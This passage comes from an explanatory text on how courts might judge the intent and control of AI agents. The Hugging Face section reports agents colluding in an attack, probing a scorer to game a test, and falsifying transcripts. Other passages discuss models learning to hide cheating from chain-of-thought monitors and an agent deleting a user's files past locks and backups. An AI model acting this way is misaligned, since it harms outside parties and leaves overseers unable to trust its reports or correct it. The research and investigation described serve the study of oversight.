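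If the evaluators had taken one point off any one of these scores, the average would have been 2.8 and the system would have been at level 2. The average can also hide large differences between scores. A system with scores of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 3 would also be at level 3, even though it abandons tasks immediately. The separate scores are more useful than the level, and Chiappetta and Mahari recommend using them to decide what to restrict. For example, a developer could reduce a system's temporal commitment by giving it less memory.

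The test has not been validated. Chiappetta and Mahari say that nobody has shown that different evaluators would give the same scores, and that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use. Even with a validated test, a court could not tell from the result whether the system intended a particular outcome. If the drafting system inserts a clause that ruins the client, its level shows how far it generally behaves like something with intentions, but not whether it was trying to harm the client, misunderstood the instructions or made a mistake.

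### What written reasoning can prove

Many current AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a *chain of thought*, often seems to state the agent's intent. If the shop agent writes that it will hide a fault from the card company and then sends a misleading message, the text is good evidence of intent only if it reflects what actually led the agent to send the message.

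In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. So if an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention an aim, that is weak evidence that the agent didn't have it.

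Training can make the absence of stated intent in a model's reasoning even less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to. When they penalised it for stating this intent, it learned to leave the intent out and still cheated. An investigator who reads an innocent chain of thought should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model to produce reasoning that looks innocent.

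Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. A person can multiply 7 by 8 in their head and write anything beside the answer, but they usually have to write out the steps to multiply two six-digit numbers. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when tasks were hard enough to require written steps, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a system that read those steps. A complicated fraud would probably leave more evidence in the reasoning than a single false sentence would.

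An explicitly stated plan is better evidence of intent than silence, but not conclusive. The agent might have written the plan as one possibility among several, or might have acted the same way without it. An investigator could delete the shop agent's note about hiding the fault and run the agent again. If it then sent an honest message, the note probably helped cause the misleading one. If it still sent a misleading message, it had some other reason, and the note might only have reported a decision already made.

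### The motive behind the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) considers why the agents took part. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group. Their evidence included about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

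METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway.

The order of events supports this. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret text they were supposed to retrieve as proof of success. If they had only wanted the answers, they could have stopped there. They went on because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. This sequence resembles the test for behavioural intent, although nobody planned it.

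The belief was false. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the text and passed. An investigator who looked only at how the test worked would have seen no reason for the agents to study the scorer, and would have needed the transcripts to learn what the agents believed. Belief matters in the same way in the case of the man with the fake bomb, who thought it was real.

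The transcripts also contain evidence of why individual agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had exchanged messages for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but believed that it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. A comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the online forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out. This suggests that an agent in that situation could refuse to take part.

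Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. This might suggest that they cared more about the group than about their own scores, but only if they thought they could still pass. Some of them thought they had already lost any chance of passing, because the answer had appeared in their transcripts. One agent was told, in a message urging it to volunteer, that it had no score left to lose. If it believed this, it gave up nothing by volunteering, so we can't tell from its choice whether the group or its own score mattered more to it.

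All of this evidence calls for caution, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed more sophisticated ones. When the agents reasoned about falsifying records, they only discussed fooling the automatic scorer, never people, and they showed no interest in altering their written reasoning. METR notes that OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning, which makes the kind of concealment Baker and colleagues observed less likely.

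There was far too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to review it, though it describes them as often unreliable. Its investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. They could study what the agents under investigation had done and written, but couldn't change the situation to see whether that model behaved differently.

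The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should be able to do: put every model involved through similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For deeper investigations, they could remove parts of the training data to see how those parts had influenced the model's behaviour. With this access, investigators could tell new copies of the agents exactly how the scorer works. If the copies then left Hugging Face alone, METR's account of the motive would be much better supported.

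### Looking inside the model

Measurements of a model's internal activity can reveal a plan before the model writes it down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line, which it then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The activity therefore helped cause the ending, and the model had chosen the word several words in advance.

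The same research shows why an AI system's explanation of its own behaviour can mislead. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of it estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the standard method taught in schools, rather than the method it had used.

Finding an aim that shapes a model's behaviour generally is harder than finding which rhyme it will use next. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the systems scoring it would reward, even when this didn't help the user. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its aim. The three teams that could examine its internal activity and training data discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

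This result is encouraging, but Marks and colleagues could check the teams' answers because they had put the aim in the model themselves. A court would have no known answer to check against. The three successful teams also had access that a developer may refuse to give an opponent in a lawsuit. Even proof that a model generally tends to please scorers would not prove that it acted on that tendency in a particular case, just as a man's greed does not prove that he committed a particular theft.

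### How people use the word "intentionally"

Jurors and judges don't always use "intentionally" as the formal definitions do. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe told each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, the chairman learns that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment, says that he doesn't care about the environment, and approves the programme. Of those who heard it, 82% said that he had harmed the environment intentionally. In the second story the programme would *help* the environment, and only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally.

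In both stories, the chairman wants profit and would approve the programme whatever happened to the environment. By Ward and colleagues' test, he intends neither effect, and under the Model Penal Code he causes both knowingly rather than purposely. The difference in people's answers therefore comes from whether the side effect is good or bad. Legal training doesn't seem to remove this difference. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Mens Rea Ascription, Expertise and Outcome Effects* (2017), found that professional judges were also more likely to call a side effect intentional the worse it was.

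This asymmetry matters for AI agents because many harms they cause are side effects. If an agent deletes a company's records to free up storage, people may call the loss intentional because it was serious, even if the agent would just as readily have freed up the space another way. Philosophers disagree about whether the asymmetry is a mistake or part of what "intentionally" means in ordinary language. Either way, such judgments are a poor guide to whether a defendant acted purposely under a statute that defines the word differently.

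### Do people think machines can know and intend?

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story in which an agent knowingly risks causing serious harm. Depending on the version, the agent was a human, a group such as a company, or a robot controlled by AI. Participants attributed similar levels of recklessness and desire to cause harm to all three, and rated their actions similarly wrong and the agents similarly blameworthy.

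Participants might have meant only that the robot behaved *as if* it knew about the risk, the way people say a car "doesn't want" to start. Stuart and Kneer therefore let them choose between saying that the robot knew and saying that it "knew", in quotation marks. Participants were generally unwilling to choose the version in quotation marks, so they did not seem to be speaking only figuratively, though they may not have had a considered theory of machine minds.

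Blaming a machine can also lead people to blame the humans involved less. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart told 347 people about an AI system that uses a new fertiliser and risks poisoning people. Participants were more willing to say that the system knew about the risk when it was described as more sophisticated. Those who said so were also more willing to blame it, and the results suggested that they then blamed its user less. Kneer and Christen (2024) found something similar when they asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were willing to hold the weapon responsible and partly excused the humans involved.

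In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people about harm caused by automated systems. Participants wanted to punish the systems even though they did not attribute a guilty mind to them, and they doubted that the punishment would deter anyone or give the systems what they deserved. This differs from Stuart and Kneer's results, perhaps because their story made the robot's awareness of the risk explicit.

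The effect of a bad outcome on how people judge a machine is also uncertain. Stuart and Kneer found that participants blamed the robot less when its action caused harm than when it did not, the reverse of how people usually judge humans. They suggest that people become more careful about blaming a machine when doing so might let a responsible person escape blame. But Hidalgo and colleagues, in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), concluded from a large set of scenarios that people judge humans mostly by their intentions and machines mostly by outcomes. The effect may depend on the scenario or the exact question, so neither finding is a safe basis for predicting how a jury would react.

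All of these studies used short stories, and most were done before AI agents were widely available. A story can state that a robot knew about a risk, whereas jurors would have to work this out from logs and expert evidence. They would also discuss the case together and receive legal instructions from a judge. But in *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen and colleagues found that ordinary people had trouble telling knowing conduct from reckless conduct even when given the Model Penal Code's definitions, though they were good at recognising purposeful conduct.

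The greater danger in a trial involving an AI agent may be that jurors judge the agent's state of mind instead of the defendant's. Because the agent has no legal status, the defendant will be a person or a company. Jurors who hear that the agent "knew" its message was false might attribute this knowledge to the company without evidence that anyone there had it. Others might decide that the agent was the real wrongdoer and acquit a manager who had ignored clear warnings. A judge could reduce both risks by telling jurors whose knowledge the prosecution has to prove.

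## What it is to be in control

As a working definition, control is the power to make what happens match an aim, even when circumstances change. Someone can intend an outcome without being in control of what happens, as Summer Yue found when an AI agent began deleting her inbox. A single success or failure isn't enough to show whether someone has control.

### Control and its neighbours

In a horse race, the jockey controls her horse's course if she can keep to her chosen line when the ground is wet or another horse cuts in. Control is easy to confuse with several other relations. A wasp that stings the horse *causes* it to bolt but can't correct its course. Crowd noise *influences* the horse's speed. A bookmaker may *predict* where the horse will finish without affecting the result. The owner *owns* the horse but can't steer it from the stand. A steward has the *authority* to order the jockey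 to pull up, but the order won't stop a bolting horse. A vet with a tranquilliser gun can *stop* the horse but can't steer it.

Owners and stewards can also control the horse, but only through the jockey. Their instructions affect where it goes as long as she follows them and can handle it. If the horse throws her, they lose control even though they keep their legal positions. A statute may define "control" more broadly.

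### Feedback and correction

In engineering, a control system has a goal, a way to measure how far things are from that goal, and a way to reduce the difference. After acting, it measures again and corrects any remaining error. This is called *feedback*. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car 80 cm out of position, and each second the driver removes half of the remaining error. After three seconds the car is 10 cm out. The driver doesn't need to know whether the wind, a slope or a soft tyre moved the car, because she responds to the error.

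A driver in a changeable side wind turns the wheel a lot, and the car's position in the lane hardly changes because her adjustments counter the wind. Someone who compared only the wheel's movements with the car's position might wrongly conclude that the wheel has little effect.

Feedback has to be timely. If a shower takes ten seconds to respond to the tap, people often turn the tap too far. Feedback also has to be accurate. If an altimeter reads 300 metres too high, an autopilot that relies on it will hold the aircraft 300 metres below the intended altitude. A controller also needs suitable responses. A thermostat connected only to a heater can't keep a room at 20 degrees on a hot day. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby generalised this point in his law of requisite variety: the more kinds of disturbance a controller has to counteract, the more kinds of response it needs.

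A thermostat brings a room back to a set temperature after a disturbance. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, but few people would say that it controls its position. Unlike the marble, the thermostat has a separate setting. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 18 degrees, the same mechanism starts working towards 18.

### Reliable success

*The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd, 2021) applies a similar idea to agents with plans. Shepherd imagines Frankie, a poor baseball player who intends to hit a home run, shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits one. Frankie had little control over whether he succeeded, because he would probably have missed if the ball had arrived an inch higher or he had been slightly more tired.

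Shepherd measures an agent's control over reaching a goal by how often the agent succeeds across a well-selected set of circumstances. In each circumstance, a plan that includes the goal must help cause the agent's behaviour. In his example, Bill aims at the bullseye 100 times and hits it 11 times, so his degree of control over hitting it is 0.11. He gets within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so he has much more control over these less precise results.

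The set of circumstances should be large enough that adding more wouldn't substantially change the success rate. Whoever selects the set should also specify what stays the same and what varies, because an amateur darts player may throw well at his own pub with his own darts and badly anywhere else. Shepherd therefore treats control as a collection of success rates for different kinds of circumstance, rather than as one basic level that an agent has.

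This matters for AI agents because developers can test them in conditions unlike those in which people use them. Suppose a booking agent succeeds 95% of the time on familiar websites and 40% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The average of the two rates, 67.5%, doesn't describe how reliable the agent is on either kind of website. A developer might prefer to quote the first rate and an injured customer the second, so a court would have to decide which conditions resembled those in the dispute.

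Having control is also different from exercising it on a particular occasion. For Shepherd, an agent exercises control only when the result is within the agent's normal range and comes about by a causal route that usually leads to such results. If Bill has some control over his darts, but sneezes as he throws and happens to hit the bullseye, he does not exercise that control in hitting it.

### What would have happened anyway

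A success rate can exaggerate control if the outcome was likely anyway. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to keep her website online overnight, and the site stays online on 92 of 100 nights that vary in traffic and technical faults. If it would have stayed online on 90 of the 100 nights with the agent switched off, the agent has shown little control.

Another agent might keep a less reliable site online on 80 nights out of 100, compared with only 10 without the agent. This agent has a lower success rate but much more control. The figures in the table include a third agent and are based on the assumption that no agent takes down a site that would have stayed online.

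| Agent | Nights online without it | Nights online with it | Nights added | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 92 | 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Second | 10 | 80 | 70 | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Third | 90 | 100 | 10 | 10 of 10 (100%) |

The third agent adds only ten nights, but it prevents every failure. It has strong control that the owner seldom needs. The difference between the first two columns shows how much an agent changed. The last column shows how well it handled the nights that needed action.

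Control can also work in only one direction. If the owner can't repair the site but can unplug the server, she can take the site offline on all 100 nights but can't keep it online when it fails. The philosopher John Bishop requires that, over a wide enough range, if the agent had intended something different, the behaviour would have differed to match. Shepherd replies that someone might carry out one plan very reliably but be unable to carry out slight variations on it. Both describe a kind of control, but Shepherd's is about reaching a particular goal, while Bishop's is closer to having a choice about what happens.

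### Guidance control and regulative control

Comparing an outcome with what would have happened anyway gives the wrong answer about whether an agent was in control when a backup would have produced the same outcome. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997) starts with an ordinary driver who steers right but could have steered left. He has *guidance control* because he actually steers the car, and *regulative control* because he could have steered it elsewhere.

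In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza use a car with dual controls to distinguish guidance control from regulative control. A learner steers right, and the instructor does nothing. If the learner had started to go another way, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car right. The learner has guidance control of the car but no regulative control over whether it turns right. If an investigator compared 100 variations of her steering, the car would turn right in every one, which would wrongly suggest that she did nothing. To measure her contribution, the investigator would also have to imagine the instructor's controls disconnected.

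For Fischer and Ravizza, guidance control requires that the mechanism behind an action be the agent's own and respond to reasons. Suppose a learner driver turns right. If there were a child in the road to the right, the process that led her to turn should be able to lead her to try something else. A driver under hypnosis might steer smoothly, but through a mechanism that isn't his own. Fischer defends this approach against four critics in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) relates engineers' idea of control to the tracking of human reasons.

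The distinction matters for responsibility. In *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, Fischer (2012) imagines that Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip would make Jones vote for Obama if he showed any inclination to vote for someone else. Jones votes for Obama without any intervention. Fischer holds him responsible, because the inactive chip played no part in his decision.

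A possible counterexample to Fischer's principle concerns John, who sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. He seems responsible for failing to save the child if he could have done so, but not if sharks would have eaten him on the way, even though he didn't know about the sharks and they played no part in his decision. Fischer replies that such facts can affect *what* John is responsible for, but not *whether* he is responsible for anything, since he is still to blame for not trying. This protects the principle, but the sharks could still matter a great deal to a court, which usually has to decide whether someone is responsible for a particular harm.

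*Designing a Guardian Angel* (Maurer, Erbach and colleagues) discusses a car that could override its human driver when it detects an imminent accident it can avoid. If the system worked perfectly, the driver would keep guidance control on an ordinary journey and could still go almost anywhere. She would lose regulative control only over whether she had the accidents the car could prevent.

An AI agent could meet part of the test for guidance control. If it learns that a hotel has closed, it may choose another, which looks like a response to a reason. The test also requires that the mechanism behind the choice be the agent's own, which is harder to show. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people make their mechanisms their own partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. An agent can adjust its bookings reliably without seeing itself this way, so reliable adjustment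 alone doesn't establish guidance control.

### Keeping control while delegating

People often introduce a technology to gain more control over a task and then fear that it is taking control away from them. In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) gives this puzzle its name and distinguishes controlling something from having control of it, and delegating control from ceding or losing it.

Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance helps to explain the first distinction. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) uses this idea as an alternative to causal theories of action. Frankfurt describes a driver who is coasting downhill and does nothing because he is happy with the car's speed and direction. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. He has control of the car even though he isn't doing any controlling at the time.

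Delegation can increase control. Suppose a woman gets up at night to feed a stove and keeps her bedroom near 18 degrees on 60 winter nights out of 100. With a thermostat, the room stays near that temperature on 98. She does less work but gets the temperature she wants more often, and she can still change the setting.

Someone can be in control while asleep. Frankfurt's driver is awake, but the woman with the thermostat is asleep and doesn't need to be ready to intervene, because the system reliably follows a limit she set in advance. Heyneman was also asleep when his agent agreed to the sponsorship. An effective spending cap would have given him similar control over the cost, even though he could not have directed the negotiation.

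Another objection is that a good result may reflect the delegate's aims rather than the delegator's. Suppose a client wants to settle a case and her lawyer settles it. If the lawyer would have settled even if told not to, the client got the result she wanted but did not control it. To find out whether she had control, we should ask what would have happened if she had wanted a trial. The same question applies to AI agents. Mukherjee and Chang warn that a research agent might use sources other than those its user explicitly specified. The user could be pleased with the report without having controlled its sources.

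People who delegate may also depend on the delegate to tell them what is happening. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid enormous losses. His managers had the authority to stop him, but he ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades, so they lacked reliable feedback. An AI agent that writes the only record of its own work can put its user in the same position. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, a July 2026 post comparing delegation to AI agents with delegation to people, argues that whether either is wise or reckless depends on factors such as the task and the controls.

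These objections limit Di Nucci's claim but don't refute it. A delegator keeps control over the parts of a task that would still go as she wanted if her wishes or the circumstances changed. Heyneman may have had some control over whether the agent looked for a speaking slot, but very little over what it promised in return.

### Does control require intent?

A thermostat controls a room's temperature, but it has no intentions if intent requires planning or consciousness. An aircraft's autopilot can correct for many more disturbances, but it too may have no intention to fly at 10,000 metres, even if the pilots who selected that altitude do. Both systems have goals in the engineering sense. Unless having such a goal is enough for intent, they show that control does not require intent.

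Suppose a user asks an AI agent to "clean up" a shared folder, meaning that it should sort the files, but the agent takes this to mean deleting everything more than a year old. It unlocks locked files to delete them, and when a backup restores some files, it deletes them again. The agent has a great deal of control relative to its own goal, but the user has very little relative to hers, and the agent's skill at overcoming obstacles makes the outcome worse for her. Whether the folder was "under control" therefore depends on whose goal we mean.

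Suppose a worker watches a robot arm and holds a stop button, intending to keep her colleagues safe. The warning light comes on two seconds before the arm would hit someone, but she needs three seconds to notice it, understand it and press the button. She has the means to stop the arm but almost no control over whether it hits anyone. The Prindle Institute similarly argues that accidents with self-driving cars often happen quickly and that intervening can make them worse.

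She would be no better off if she had plenty of time but her screen wrongly showed the arm standing still. Panic could also keep her from deciding to press the button. Shepherd's account of *voluntary control* requires that nothing block the agent from forming the relevant plan, so a phobia can remove voluntary control even if the person would succeed once they decided to act. If the button was disconnected, then, like John with the sharks, she may be to blame for not trying to stop the arm, but not for failing to stop it.

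A stop button that works in time gives the operator control only over stopping. That may be enough for an industrial robot, but stopping a surgical robot halfway through an incision could injure the patient. A person who needs to keep the patient safe must also be able to finish the operation or hand it to someone who can.

People can *have* control over something without aiming at it. A pianist who practises at night, for example, has control over the noise that wakes the baby next door. *Exercising* control, however, requires a goal. On Shepherd's account, an event is not under an agent's control if it plays no part in furthering the agent's plan, so he would not say that the pianist exercised control in waking the baby. A court that asks whether she could have prevented the noise needs to know only that she had control over it.

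### When two parties are in control, and when neither is

Two parties can both be in control if they control different things. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, treats the driver and vehicle as one unit with several control loops operating at once. For example, a car with lane-keeping might correct its position in the lane while the driver chooses the route and decides when to overtake.

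Agents can also share control over one thing. Suppose a safe opens only when two managers turn their keys together. Each manager has control over keeping it shut, whatever the other wants, but only the pair has control over opening it. Saying that each has half the control would be misleading, because a manager's power depends on which result they want.

Two parties can't both have full control over the same thing if their aims conflict. If a heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 18 run in the same room, each counteracts the other. If the heater is powerful enough to hold the room at 22 anyway, it controls the temperature. If they are evenly matched, the room may settle at 20, which is neither machine's target.

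A plan can succeed even when neither party is in control. In *Joint Guidance*, Mattei (2025) imagines two climbers, Alice and Bob, who plan to lean back on the count of three and descend a cliff together with their harnesses linked. On "three", both faint from anxiety. Their bodies slump into the right position, and the harness system lowers them in synchrony, as planned. Mattei uses the case to argue that acting together requires a capacity to guide the action jointly as well as a shared intention. The climbers had practised and might well have been able to control the descent while conscious, but they did not control this one.

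Control can also lapse when one party hands it to another. Suppose a lane-keeping system switches off because the road markings have faded, and the driver doesn't hear the warning. She thinks the car is steering, so for the next four seconds nobody corrects its course. If the road is straight and there is no wind, the car may stay in its lane anyway, as it would with nobody in the driver's seat.

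## Meaningful human control and human oversight

The worker with the stop button had a role in operating the robot arm but almost no control over whether it hit anyone. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers use the phrase *meaningful human control* to distinguish real control from a nominal role like hers.

### Control over autonomous weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Article 36, a British campaign group, called in 2013 for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It later explained that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, doesn't have control in any substantial sense.

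Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. In September 2026 its group of experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the review conference that ended on 21 November gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. At the end of 2026 there is still no treaty specifically on human control of autonomous weapons.

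The drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and states disagreed about what should follow if a weapon lacks it. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft would have banned the use of weapons that lacked it. By January 2026, the draft required human judgement and control but did not clearly ban weapons without them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for an explicit ban and put less emphasis on which adjective the text used.

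The elements agreed in September require control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict. Since control is required for the sake of compliance, a state could argue that a very accurate weapon needs less of it. But someone who thinks that machines should never decide whom to kill would object to the weapon even if it never broke the law.

The parties still disagreed widely at a preparatory meeting that month, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control and wanted to negotiate a protocol. Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. The United States praised the agreed paragraphs on control and human judgement. Earlier in the year it had declined to accept fixed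 thresholds that could constrain military operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Turkey had already stated, according to another United Nations transcript, that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

The parties also argued over whether people must be able to predict what a weapon will do. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defended a draft requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final text drops all four terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says states including Russia and the United States weakened the text. According to the experts' chair, the final text still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in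 different circumstances. This requirement is looser, but a commander who could not meet it would have no basis for deciding when to use the weapon.

It is harder to settle when people must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that in 2025 the chair asked whether people can exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. Italy's delegate, commenting on the agreed text, said that control may be direct or indirect. The chair also distinguished a group of targets that military personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the weapon chooses. An officer who picks out a column of tanks and launches a weapon at it has decided what the weapon will attack, even if it steers itself. If she instead programs it to find and destroy any tanks in a valley, she has decided only what kind of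 target it will attack, and the weapon selects the particular tanks.

### Tracking and tracing

The weapons debate left open what makes human control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes an answer. It extends guidance control, which requires a mechanism that responds to reasons, to systems made up of people and machines. To be under meaningful human control, such a system must meet two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*.

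*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a hiring system that can be used to test both. Applicants record answers to set questions, and software scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The software was trained on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer, who wants to save time and discriminate less, chooses the pass mark but gets no explanation of the scores.

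Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons. A thermometer tracks temperature because the mercury moves when the temperature changes and stays still when only the humidity does. To test the hiring system in the same way, an investigator could:

1. Identify the people whose reasons matter and what those reasons are. The employer has reason to choose people who would do the job well, and to treat applicants fairly.
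2. Change something that bears on those reasons. If an applicant were better at the job, the score should rise.
3. Change something that doesn't. If an equally good applicant smiled less because of a facial injury, the score should stay the same.

If the score fell in the last case, the system would be tracking smiles instead of ability.

Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others could justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The employer may accept that she is responsible for whom she hires, but she doesn't know what the scores measure. An engineer may know what they measure but not think he is responsible for hiring decisions. If nobody else meets both requirements, the system fails the tracing condition.

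Putting a person in the process doesn't guarantee either condition. If a manager confirms every rejection without seeing the interviews, the system is no more responsive to ability than before, and she understands it no better. A system could also meet both conditions without anyone approving its individual decisions, so the account allows for control by someone who is asleep, like the woman with the thermostat. But the account leaves a lot to judgement. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask, for example, how designers should decide who the relevant person is and how an AI system could recognise a moral reason.

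They suggest specifying where a system *ought* to operate as well as where it can. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it. The hiring software might be able to score applicants for any job, but the employer might still rule out using it for jobs where facial expressions are irrelevant. They also suggest that people should be responsible only in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. This would protect a manager whose employer tells her to approve the scores but gives her no means of checking them.

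### Which reasons, and whose?

A system can respond well to some of a person's reasons and ignore others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish *proximal* reasons, which are close in time to an action and concern only that action, from *distal* reasons, such as plans, values and social norms. A driver's reason to brake now is proximal, while her plan to get home safely rather than quickly is distal. A self-driving car might respond to her proximal reasons by braking for every pedestrian and merging smoothly, yet ignore her plan by choosing a fast, dangerous road over a slower, safe one.

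*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) argues that meaningful control requires tracking the reasons that justify an action, rather than those that motivate people. Suppose an employer likes applicants who resemble her current staff. Hiring software that selected such applicants would follow her wishes closely, but it would ignore other applicants' claim to fair treatment.

He also sees a difficulty with this. If fairness is a reason for everyone, a system that tracks fairness tracks the employer's reasons no more than a stranger's, so tracking alone can't show who is responsible for the system. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply that many reasons attach to a person's role. An employer owes applicants a fair procedure because she is their prospective employer, and a stranger doesn't have that reason. The reply works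 best when one person has a clearly defined role. It is less helpful for deciding whose reasons an autonomous weapon should track, since commanders, soldiers and civilians all have a claim.

The tracking condition also points to a problem that remains even when everyone knows who is responsible. A responsibility gap exists when nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility for a harm. A manufacturer could prevent this gap by promising to accept responsibility for every injury its delivery robot causes, but the promise would not make the robot safer. *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) calls the remaining problem a *control gap*, which exists when people lack the control they ought to have over a system. Closing it means reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

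### How well people supervise machines

The most obvious way to close a control gap is to have a person watch the system and step in when it goes wrong, but experiments suggest that people are often bad at this. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a car that can complete a whole trip by itself. The driver may take her hands off the wheel but must stay alert throughout and be ready to take over.

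Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. The participants had to catch any engine fault the system missed. They caught about 33% of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a further experiment, people whose only task was to watch the engines did very well, so the faults were not hard to see. People with other work to do stopped checking a system that seemed to behave consistently.

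A person supervising an automated system can also do worse than someone working without one. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students performed a simulated flight task. All had instruments that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Some also followed the aid's advice when the instruments contradicted it. Researchers call this tendency to rely too much on automated advice *automation bias*.

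Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but even experts miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the scans. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

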